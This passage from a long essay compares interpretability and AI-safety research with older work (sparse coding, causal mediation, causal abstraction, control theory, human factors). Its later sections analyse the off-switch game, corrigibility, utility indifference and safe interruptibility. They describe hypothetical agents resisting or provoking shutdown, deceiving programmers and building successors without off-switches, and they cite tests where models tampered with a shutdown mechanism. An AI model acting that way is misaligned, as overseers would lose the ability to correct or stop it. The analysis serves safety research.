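Casper concluded that many of the Circuits contributions were "not very novel". He is right that related work came first, but his case that superposition is the same thing as entanglement is weaker. If two features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, so the representation is entangled, but rotating the axes separates the features completely. If there are three features and only two neurons, no rotation can give each feature its own neuron. Superposition is therefore one cause of entanglement, with its own remedies, and methods that only change the axes will fail on it. The work of Arora and colleagues is closer to superposition because the word meanings they studied share too few dimensions for each to have its own, though they studied one fixed vector per word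 rather than a running network.

Casper found that Olah and colleagues mentioned the disentanglement literature once in their 2020 article, without a citation. He thought they probably knew it, and he granted that most of it concerned autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. He also conceded that Elhage and colleagues discussed earlier research much more thoroughly in 2022, when they studied superposition in small networks. But he thought the discussion of related work in their research on an activation function that makes neurons in the same layer compete made the technique seem newer than it was. An image classifier from 2012 had already used a form of such competition.

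### Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

If features overlap, a researcher can try to pull them apart again. A sparse autoencoder does this with a wide hidden layer, which may have many times more units than the activations $x$ have dimensions. It computes a code $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$ as

$$f=\max(0,\,W_e x+b_e)\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

and training typically minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$. The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises active units, so each input activates only a few of them, and researchers hope that each unit then stands for one intelligible feature. Anthropic's 2023 results with this method set off a wave of further studies.

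The objective is close to that of sparse coding, which Arora and colleagues used to recover word meanings. They looked for a shared set of directions such that each word vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven NLP papers on sparse encoding from 2018 to 2023, and the earliest describes a sparse autoencoder trained on word vectors. NLP researchers therefore had largely the same idea first. Anthropic did not hide the connection, since its paper's title includes "dictionary learning", an established name for this family of methods.

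Later work studied language model activations instead of word vectors. A word vector is the same in every sentence, but activations depend on context, so a sparse autoencoder can pick out features of whole passages. Researchers can also switch a feature on or off inside the running model and see how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the method still relies on the older assumptions that features are sparse and combine linearly, and that its results still need resource-intensive causal tests.

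### Two communities and four senses of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a historical accident that two groups came to study the same models with so little contact. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" while working on computer vision, where most interpretability researchers made saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that mattered to a network's decision. He wanted to distinguish this work from his study of circuits, which was new within computer vision. In 2021 his group moved to language models. NLP researchers had never relied mainly on saliency maps and were already studying neurons, directions and internal components. They had run a popular workshop on interpretability since 2018 and had their own track at the main NLP conference from 2020.

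The newcomers mostly published elsewhere, and many came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning. Popular guides for them often began with work from 2021 or 2022. As the two groups' methods converged, the word "mechanistic" lost its fixed meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses of the word, and Hewitt and Liang's study of probes fits only two of them.

| Sense of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Hewitt and Liang's study? |
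|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | No |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially language models | Yes |

The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas suggested on Twitter that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network". He had earlier written of "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi wrote that one reported ability of language models reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper, though he granted that current models probably did it much better. Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the newer community rediscover known geometry, and recommended a paper that would let its members "skip some steps".

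A handful of tweets cannot show how common the neglect was, and several of these mix complaint with praise. Saphra and Wiegreffe add evidence from the papers themselves. They compare older NLP papers on word vectors, attention, single neurons and probes with newer work that pursued similar aims or met the same criticisms.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newer community for the field's "newfound popularity", its energy and much of its money. Some of that community's findings went further than earlier ones. NLP researchers had described the behavior of individual *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one word to another. In 2022 Olsson, Olah and colleagues explained how pairs of heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, so that a model that has read "A B A" predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe say such discoveries excited NLP researchers too.

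### Old pitfalls and new controls

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community is repeating the older one's debates, including whether a correlation is enough and how powerful a probe should be. Their example is the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate layers as if they were its final output. Critics said that it, like earlier probes, gave an incomplete causal explanation. This repetition is better evidence of wasted effort than a missing citation is, because critics had to repeat a published objection. Nobody has measured how much research time this wasted.

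Safety researchers now know about control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, credits Hewitt and Liang and gives their formula for selectivity. It says a control task "assigns random labels to inputs", but omits that the same word always gets the same tag, which is what makes the test work. If every example had a fresh random label, nothing a probe memorised would help it on new text, so even the most powerful probe would score at chance and look as selective as a linear one.

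*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea more carefully. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers transplant them. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave each word one tag. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position helps prediction. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

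A probe meant to detect lying needs similar care. Burns and colleagues did not test theirs on deliberate deception, because they knew of no suitable evaluation. If the dishonest examples in such a test are mostly about crime or cheating, a probe can score well by detecting the topic rather than the dishonesty. Random tags would not reveal this, because they test the probe's capacity to memorise and the fault is in the examples, but including honest statements about crime and cheating would reveal it.

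## Activation patching and causal inference

A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher can replace an activation with the one the network computed for another input, let the run continue, and see how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability researchers call this activation patching. The reasoning behind it comes from epidemiology and causal inference, the study of how to establish causes from data. NLP researchers applied it to language models in 2020.

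### Direct and indirect effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), considered a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. If aspirin also affects the disease, the drug acts partly through the aspirin, which is then a *mediator*, and partly by other routes. Let $x$ stand for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment. $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin a patient takes under treatment, and $Y_x$ is the patient's recovery. Averaged over patients, the total effect (TE), natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

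$$\text{TE}=E[Y_x]-E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$\text{NDE}=E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}]-E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$\text{NIE}=E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}]-E[Y_{x^*}]$$

To define the direct effect, one imagines giving patients the drug but keeping their aspirin dose at what they would have taken without the drug. To define the indirect effect, one imagines withholding the drug but giving them the aspirin dose they would have taken with it.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the patient recovers only when given the drug, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is that of the drug without aspirin, and the indirect effect is that of aspirin without the drug, so both are 0.

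An ordinary trial cannot measure these quantities, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Much of Pearl's paper is therefore about the assumptions under which a statistician can estimate them.

Researchers in causal inference have renamed ideas too. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined the "pure" direct effect in 1992, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that Pearl adopted their definition but called the effect "natural". Pearl cited them in his footnotes, so his readers could find the earlier work.

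### Gender bias in GPT-2

A researcher can run a network on the same sentence any number of times and change any of its activations, so the trial's difficulty disappears. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this approach to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The treatment was changing one word, and the mediators were neurons and attention heads.

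Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, about 92.6 here. A neuron's indirect effect is the change when "nurse" stays in the sentence but the neuron is given the value it had for "man". Its direct effect is the change when "man" replaces "nurse" but the neuron keeps the value it had for "nurse". Giving a neuron its value from a different input in this way is activation patching, though the paper used another name for it.

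In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them, and about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of the whole set. The heads worked mostly independently, so their separate effects added up to nearly their joint effect. But the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, while changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. For the heads, the direct and indirect effects also roughly added up to the total, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the definitions don't guarantee it. An untrained network showed almost no bias. Results for another family of models, which includes BERT, were mixed and depended on how the researchers scored possible continuations.

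An indirect effect measures how much of a change passes through a component but does not establish what the component represents. A group at Stanford developed a method for determining this.

### Moving a sum from one run to another

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, begin with a simple model of how a network might do its task. Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers. Perhaps it adds the first two, stores the result in some activation, and then adds the third. To test this, they run the network on (4,5,6), copy that activation, and insert it into a run on (1,2,3). They call this an *interchange intervention*. If the activation stores the sum of the first two numbers, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. Other contents would lead to other outputs:

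| What the activation stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| First number only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Second number only | 1 + 5 + 3 = 9 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

Two of the possibilities give 9, so a single swap may not be conclusive. Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. If it does, and the predictions for the simple model's other variables do too, the simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network, which means that changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. They took this concept from causal inference and cite the theorists who developed it between 2016 and 2020.

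Geiger and colleagues then tested networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. A network based on BERT was right on 88.5% of the test examples, and an older type of network on 46.3%. For each part of the proposed explanation, they took 1,000 examples and tried all one million ordered pairs. No explanation held for every pair, so they looked for the largest set of examples on which it did. These sets were substantial for almost every part of the explanation in the BERT network, and much smaller in the older one.

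They also trained probes on the same activations, and the probes detected the relation between two noun phrases in almost every location tested, even after correcting for selectivity. But interchange interventions showed that the network used this information in only a few places. A safety researcher who knew this result would have had good reason to distrust even a well-controlled probe.

Vig and colleagues use the same operation as the Stanford group, but they measure how much the output changes, while the Stanford group predicts what the output should become. Geiger and colleagues name the method in Vig's paper as one of only two earlier general methods they knew of for intervening inside a network.

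### A misplaced credit

In 2022 Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, wrote a popular guide to the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he credited activation patching to that year's ROME paper, which used it to edit what a model had learned. They name Vig and colleagues and a 2020 paper by Geiger and others as the first to apply it to neural networks. ROME also used a variant of the method, in which its researchers corrupted activations with random noise and then selectively restored them. The charge holds against the guide because earlier work had used the same method and the guide credited ROME instead. Newcomers who relied on the guide would have dated the method two years late and had no reason to look for the NLP research on it.

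### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposes testing an explanation of a network by replacing activations in every way that the explanation implies is harmless. The researcher draws one diagram of the network's computation and another of the explanation, and states which parts correspond. A program then works backwards from the output. If an activation is important according to the explanation, the program replaces it with one from a randomly chosen input for which the explanation gives the same value. If it is unimportant, the replacement can come from any random input. The program repeats this for whatever feeds into each important part, so one run can combine activations from many inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

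In the adding network, causal scrubbing could replace the stored sum in a run on (1,2,3) with the one from (3,0,8), because 3 + 0 is also 3. It could also replace the third number with the one from (7,7,3). The output should still be 6. Causal scrubbing uses replacements that should not change the output, whereas the Stanford test on (4,5,6) uses one that should change it in a particular way.

Redwood's researchers scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. They first tested explanations of a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. Two partial explanations scored 88% and 84%, and their combination scored 72%. They also tested the usual account of how pairs of attention heads continue a repeated pattern. A simple version scored 35%, and a more detailed one scored 86%.

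Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, admitted a few months later that he did not really know what such percentages meant. He later said the work mainly contributed negative results about interpretability, which led his team to abandon that line of research.

The write-up discusses three kinds of related work: removing components, ROME's noise method, and another safety group's theory of informal arguments. It mentions neither Vig nor Geiger. Another version, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, says of how to evaluate explanations of networks that "there hasn't been much work on this question". That described the literature poorly, since the Stanford group had been publishing on the question since 2020, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that Li, Nye and Andreas had used the group's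 method in 2021. Redwood's researchers also argued at length for replacing activations with ones from other inputs instead of zeros or averages. Vig and Geiger had both already replaced activations this way. The Redwood researchers later said that they had judged the Stanford work different and omitted it by accident.

Whether Redwood's method differed from the Stanford group's is debatable. A reader who pointed out the resemblance was told that the algorithms were "pretty different". Another commenter listed four differences, including that the Stanford group made one replacement at a time and Redwood made all of them at once, but considered them "differences in implementation of fundamentally the same idea". The commenter later corrected the list because newer Stanford papers also made several replacements at once.

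The omission probably did little harm. Shlegeris later considered whether a simpler method would have been enough and concluded that it would not, because he wanted one number for a whole explanation. The 2021 Stanford measure gave a separate number for each part. Redwood would therefore have had to build something new anyway, but its readers had to work out for themselves how the two methods were related.

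### Does causal abstraction include causal scrubbing?

The Stanford researchers later argued that many interpretability methods are instances of causal abstraction. The first version of their paper, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), listed mediation analysis and circuit-based explanations among these methods, but not causal scrubbing. The published version, *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), added causal scrubbing.

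The argument holds for causal scrubbing's replacements. An ordinary interchange intervention copies an activation from an unaltered run, but causal scrubbing copies activations from runs that already contain replacements. The parentheses test combined up to 51 inputs in this way. *Causal Abstraction* covers such cases with *recursive* interchange interventions, which set an activation to the value it would have had under an earlier intervention.

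The two methods can still give different results for the same explanation. Suppose a separate faulty component makes the adding network's answers one too high for half the inputs and one too low for the rest. An explanation that ignores this component passes causal scrubbing, because swapping one error for another leaves the average size of the error at one. It fails a strict interchange test, because it predicts 12 and the network outputs 11 or 13. Which test is better depends on whether one wants to explain the network's average performance or its individual answers.

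Causal scrubbing also treats each route through the network separately, so one activation can take different values for the different parts of the network that use it. In causal abstraction, the activation has a single value unless the researcher first redraws the network with duplicate copies of it. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that each method they studied accepts some explanations that another rejects. Garriga-Alonso had helped to develop causal scrubbing. Their comparison predates the published Stanford article, but the methods still differ on what counts as passing, even when their replacements are described in a common language. Causal abstraction came first, and the ideas are largely but not entirely the same.

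### Finite factored sets

Readers of the post in which Casper made his charge raised a harder case, Scott Garrabrant's theory of causation, called *finite factored sets*. Pearl's method starts with variables already chosen, whereas Garrabrant's starts with all the possible states of a situation and looks for independent factors that together determine the state. One variable comes before another if it depends on only some of the factors that the other depends on.

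For example, suppose a switch is on 70% of the time, and a lamp disagrees with it 10% of the time whether the switch is on or off. Knowing that the switch and lamp are related isn't enough to tell which comes first, but we can define a third variable, whether the two agree. They disagree equally often for both positions of the switch, but about 5% of the time when the lamp is on and 21% when it is off. The switch and the agreement therefore behave as independent factors, and the lamp depends on both, so the switch comes first.

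One reader complained that the forum's knowledge of causality had stopped at Pearl's textbook. Academic researchers in causal representation learning were already asking how to study causes when nobody has defined the variables, as when the data are the pixels of an image. Another reader found nothing resembling Garrabrant's finite factored sets in the survey this critic had linked. The critic replied that the academics had a different theory but were asking the same question, and doubted that people unfamiliar with the academic research would improve on it.

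Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets and the academic literature share only a question, which is not enough to call one theory a reinvention of the other. With activation patching, by contrast, a reader can compare the operations step by step. The critic had not seen the academic literature mentioned in any post on finite factored sets. If no post mentions it, that supports a complaint about credit. The argument that neglecting this literature hurt the research was a general one about the odds of success. Neither reader named an academic result that would have solved a problem Garrabrant was working on.

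### A shared literature

Contact between interpretability and causal inference has since increased. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) surveys interpretability research in terms of mediation analysis and criticises most studies for evaluating their explanations ad hoc, a criticism Redwood had also made in 2022. Geiger, Nanda and Lawrence Chan, the first-named author of causal scrubbing, helped organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a major machine-learning conference in 2024.

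The 2025 article *Causal Abstraction* is the fullest attempt to join the two literatures. It extends the theory from causal inference and presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers who study causal models have begun to cite this work. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites four papers by Geiger and his co-authors alongside research on how to choose experiments that reveal causal structure.

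## Off-switches, corrigibility and control theory

Engineers had devices for regulating and stopping machines long before anyone worried that an AI system might resist shutdown. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course by measuring and correcting it, was well established by 1960, and other researchers studied the people who supervise automatic equipment. Three AI safety papers from 2015 and 2016 returned to the off-switch. Part of their mathematics was old, as one of them acknowledged. The main problem they addressed, a machine with a reason to disable its own off-switch, was largely new, but they covered the person who presses the switch in much less depth than the older fields did.

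### The off-switch game and the value of information

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would leave its off-switch alone. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person wants. When considering an action, it can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which has a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

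Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person always judges rightly, a robot that waits gets 10 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which averages 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. In general the gain is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

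where $U$ is the action's value to the person and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person allows exactly the beneficial actions, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

Decision analysts have known this calculation since the 1960s as the value of information. Free information can't lower the expected result for someone who can ignore it. An oil company deciding whether to drill, with the same odds and stakes, would gain 4 from a perfect geological survey and should pay up to that much for it. In the off-switch game, the person's decision provides the information, as the survey does for the company. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the older theorem. Their contribution was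 to treat the off-switch as a source of information about the robot's own objective. Researchers had usually ignored uncertainty about rewards, because a robot that cannot learn more about its reward behaves the same if it uses the average reward.

People make mistakes, however. If the person errs at rate $e$ in both directions, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which exceeds 2 only while $e$ is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off-switch. They also analysed a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is

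$$\Delta=\sigma^2E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's choices depend on the action's value. The second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random.

Greater uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, but a robot that is too unsure keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance that designers have to find.

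### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had posed the off-switch problem a year earlier in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function usually has a reason to resist, because it can achieve more by continuing to run.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) tries to combine two utility functions, $U_N$ for normal work and $U_S$, which rewards shutting down once someone presses a button. Suppose the agent expects 10 from continuing its work. If shutting down after a press is worth 0, the agent will try to prevent the press, perhaps by deceiving its programmers. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent will try to provoke a press, possibly by doing harm. Shutting down must be worth exactly 10 for the agent to have no reason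 to do either.

The agent's prospects change as it works, so the compensation has to change too. *Utility indifference*, a page on LessWrong, credits a technical report by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford with the first proposal for solving this problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that takes a first action $a$ receives $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S+f(a)$ if someone does, where

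$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-E[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

The agent then expects the same utility in both cases, so it has no incentive to make a press more or less likely. But it may still have strong preferences about the circumstances in which the press happens. Suppose a coin toss gives it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, an unpressed button always means heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and arranges to be shut down if the coin lands tails.

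The agent also has no reason to pass its shutdown behaviour on to anything it builds. Suppose it writes software for heavy construction machines, and software that obeys the shutdown button would take one second longer to write. The agent will write software that ignores the button, however much damage the machines might do after the agent itself has shut down.

Soares and colleagues also doubted that uncertainty about utility would solve the problem. In their example, the programmers tell an agent to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist attempts to stop it drugging people. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this failure only because it is trying to maximise what the person really wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also notes that the result depends on an AI that already tries to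 optimise a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists building a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved problem. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment of a certain kind, in which the agent can shut itself down or tamper with its reward. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions Nayebi's alternative, which ranks several goals so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one.

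### Safe interruptibility

A system that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its off-switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Ignoring travel time, an outdoor trip is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator meant the shutdowns as a precaution, but the robot learned from them as if they were part of the task.

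Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose $r=0$ and $\gamma=0.9$. The best next action is worth 10, but half the time the operator forces the robot to take one worth 0. Q-learning's target is always 9, because it uses the best available action whatever the robot did. Sarsa's target is either 9 or 0, averaging 4.5, so the robot learns to avoid the places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that the bias from interruptions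 vanishes in the long run. Sarsa is also safely interruptible if its target uses an action that the robot would have chosen for itself.

The proofs require the robot to keep exploring everywhere, so it has to ignore some presses of the button. On one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong allow, the chance that it obeys at step $t$ is $1-1/\log t$, which is only about 93% after a million steps. A second press would usually work, because the robot makes a new random draw at every step, but an engineer responsible for an emergency stop could hardly accept this failure rate.

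### Feedback, delay and Wiener's warning

Control engineers distinguish the *plant*, such as a furnace or an aircraft, from the *controller*, which measures the plant and adjusts it. Using a measured result to adjust what comes next is called feedback. According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues developed a science of feedback systems, which Wiener named cybernetics, while designing an anti-aircraft cannon during the Second World War.

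Feedback can do harm if it comes too late. Let $x_t$ be the error at step $t$, and let the controller subtract $k$ times the error it observes. Then $x_{t+1}=(1-k)x_t$, and the system is stable, meaning the error dies out, if $k$ is between 0 and 2. With $k=1.2$, an error of 1 becomes −0.2 and then 0.04. If each observation arrives one step late, $x_{t+1}=x_t-kx_{t-1}$, and the error dies out only if $k$ is between 0 and 1. The system is now unstable with $k=1.2$, and the error goes through swings that grow by about 10% a step.

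In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener applied this thinking to machines that learn. He wrote that people also act by feedback, so the power to stop a machine is not enough if they lack the information to use it. When a machine works faster than its owners can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really want.

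He also compared intelligent machines to enslaved people, whose owners wanted them to be both clever and obedient. He wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This is close to the problem of corrigibility, and Wiener gave the warning first, but he did not work out when a machine would resist its owner or how to build one that would not. People in the safety community have noticed the connection. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, remarks on the paper's strong overlap with the forum's own discussions of AI risk.

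Wiener's factory owner has a working switch, and the machine does not try to disable it. He fails because he does not know in time that he should use it. The person in the off-switch game does not have this problem, because the robot announces its plan and waits.

### Supervisors, levels of automation and emergency stops

In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisory control for systems that move from one event to the next, such as production lines. A supervisor, usually a program, watches the events. It can forbid some of them, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown. Ramadge and Wonham showed that a supervisor can hold the system to a set $K$ of permitted sequences exactly when no event outside its power leads out of that set:

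$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u\cap L\subseteq\overline{K}$$

$L$ contains every sequence the system can produce, $\overline{K}$ contains the permitted sequences and all their beginnings, and $\Sigma_u$ contains the events the supervisor cannot forbid.

Suppose a robot in the control room could cut the wire to its off-switch. The supervisor can lock the door to the room but cannot stop a robot inside from cutting the wire. A rule that lets the robot in but forbids cutting the wire therefore fails the test, and the supervisor has to keep the robot out. The theory can deal with a machine that disables its controller, as long as the engineer has listed that event, but it does not cover why the robot might cut the wire.

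Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank studied human supervisors in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their ten-level scale of automation runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything, including deciding what to tell the person. At one middle level, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next, it acts unless the person stops it in time. This difference doesn't matter in the off-switch game, because the person always answers. But if the person is distracted and doesn't respond, the computer does not act at the first level and goes ahead at the second.

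Near the end of their paper, Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent constructing a building should stop controlling its heavy machinery the moment someone presses the shutdown button, even if that endangers people nearby. Engineers who design emergency stops had also faced this question. Machine-safety standards had long distinguished cutting the power at once from first bringing the machine to a controlled halt, and left the choice to a risk analysis. These standards would have been a useful place to start, though they don't cover how an autonomous agent should wind up a building project.

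Some machines also shut themselves down. A nuclear reactor has automatic systems that stop the chain reaction when its instruments show dangerous conditions. One of Soares and colleagues' criteria, that an agent should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown, fits this practice badly. They were concerned about an agent that does harm to get people to press its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

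### A plant with a stake in its controller

Standard control theory describes how a controlled system, such as a furnace, responds to its inputs. It has no need to model what the system would gain, because a furnace that drifts, breaks or even burns out its thermostat gains nothing by doing so. Soares and colleagues agree that it is straightforward to make a simple agent stop when someone presses a button. The problem they study arises when an agent can consider disabling the shutdown code, deceiving its programmers or building successors without buttons. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites tests in which some AI models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

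Control theorists have studied opponents too. Since the 1950s they have analysed pursuit, in which a missile and its target respond to each other. In robust control, the designer treats disturbances as if an opponent had chosen the worst ones possible. Security researchers assume that attackers may falsify a factory's sensor readings or take over its controls. Designers can use such methods to work out how much damage a hostile machine could do and how to limit it.

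They take the opponent's aims as given, however, whereas Soares and colleagues want to choose the agent's aims so that it never becomes an opponent. Soares and colleagues compared restraining an agent that already wants to resist with fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. A control engineer might reply that feedback routinely cancels one influence with another. But feedback works because the engineer can predict how the controlled system will respond, and an agent that searches for ways round its controller may find one the engineer didn't anticipate.

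The nearest older work concerns games in which a leader sets incentives so that a follower's best response also serves the leader. Control theorists have studied these games since the 1970s, and contract theory addresses a similar problem with employees. Unlike a furnace, the follower has a stake in the outcome, but these models usually assume that its preferences are fixed and that it cannot switch off the incentive scheme. Game-theoretic control therefore covers only part of the safety papers' problem, which was largely new. Someone who had read the control literature first would still have had to do most of the work.

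### Operators who lose the skill to intervene

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, knew more about the human in the off-switch game. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes the two ironies of trying to design the operator out: the designer's own errors can become a major source of trouble, and the operator still has to do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate.

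Stopping or rescuing a process takes skill, and Bainbridge distinguished the manual skill needed to steady it from the cognitive skill needed to diagnose the fault. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target, much like the controller that received error signals too late. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who mostly watches a reliable machine may be out of practice when it fails. Her paper had less than three pages of text. *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review that reused her title, still proposed research on the issues she had raised.

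In the off-switch game, nothing the robot does affects how often the person errs. Extending the earlier example to better robots shows why this matters:

| How often the robot's action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who errs at rate e | Waiting pays while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

When the stakes are equal, waiting for the person is worthwhile only if the person is wrong less often than the robot. A robot that is right 99% of the time also gives the person very little practice at overruling it. If Bainbridge is right that unused skills decline, the person's error rate $e$ is likely to rise just as the highest error rate that justifies waiting falls.

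The person's errors may also be one-sided. Someone who has learned to trust a machine may approve whatever it proposes. In the first example, this person would allow every action, good or bad. Waiting would then be worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as acting at once, so the switch would add no value even though it still worked.

The two traditions also suggest different responses to human error. Once the person errs too often, the robot in the game does best to bypass the switch. An engineer who had read Bainbridge would try to reduce the error rate, for instance with regular practice or better displays. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied when robots have an incentive to bypass people and did not recommend that they do so. They allowed for human error but left out the designer's power to change the error rate, which was the older field's main concern.

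They also assumed that a system can ask for human review without limit, although a person can review only so many proposals. *The Oversight Game* studies when to use limited human oversight. Neglecting human factors may therefore have narrowed the remedies that safety researchers considered, although no system is known to have turned out worse as a result.

### Citations and calls to borrow

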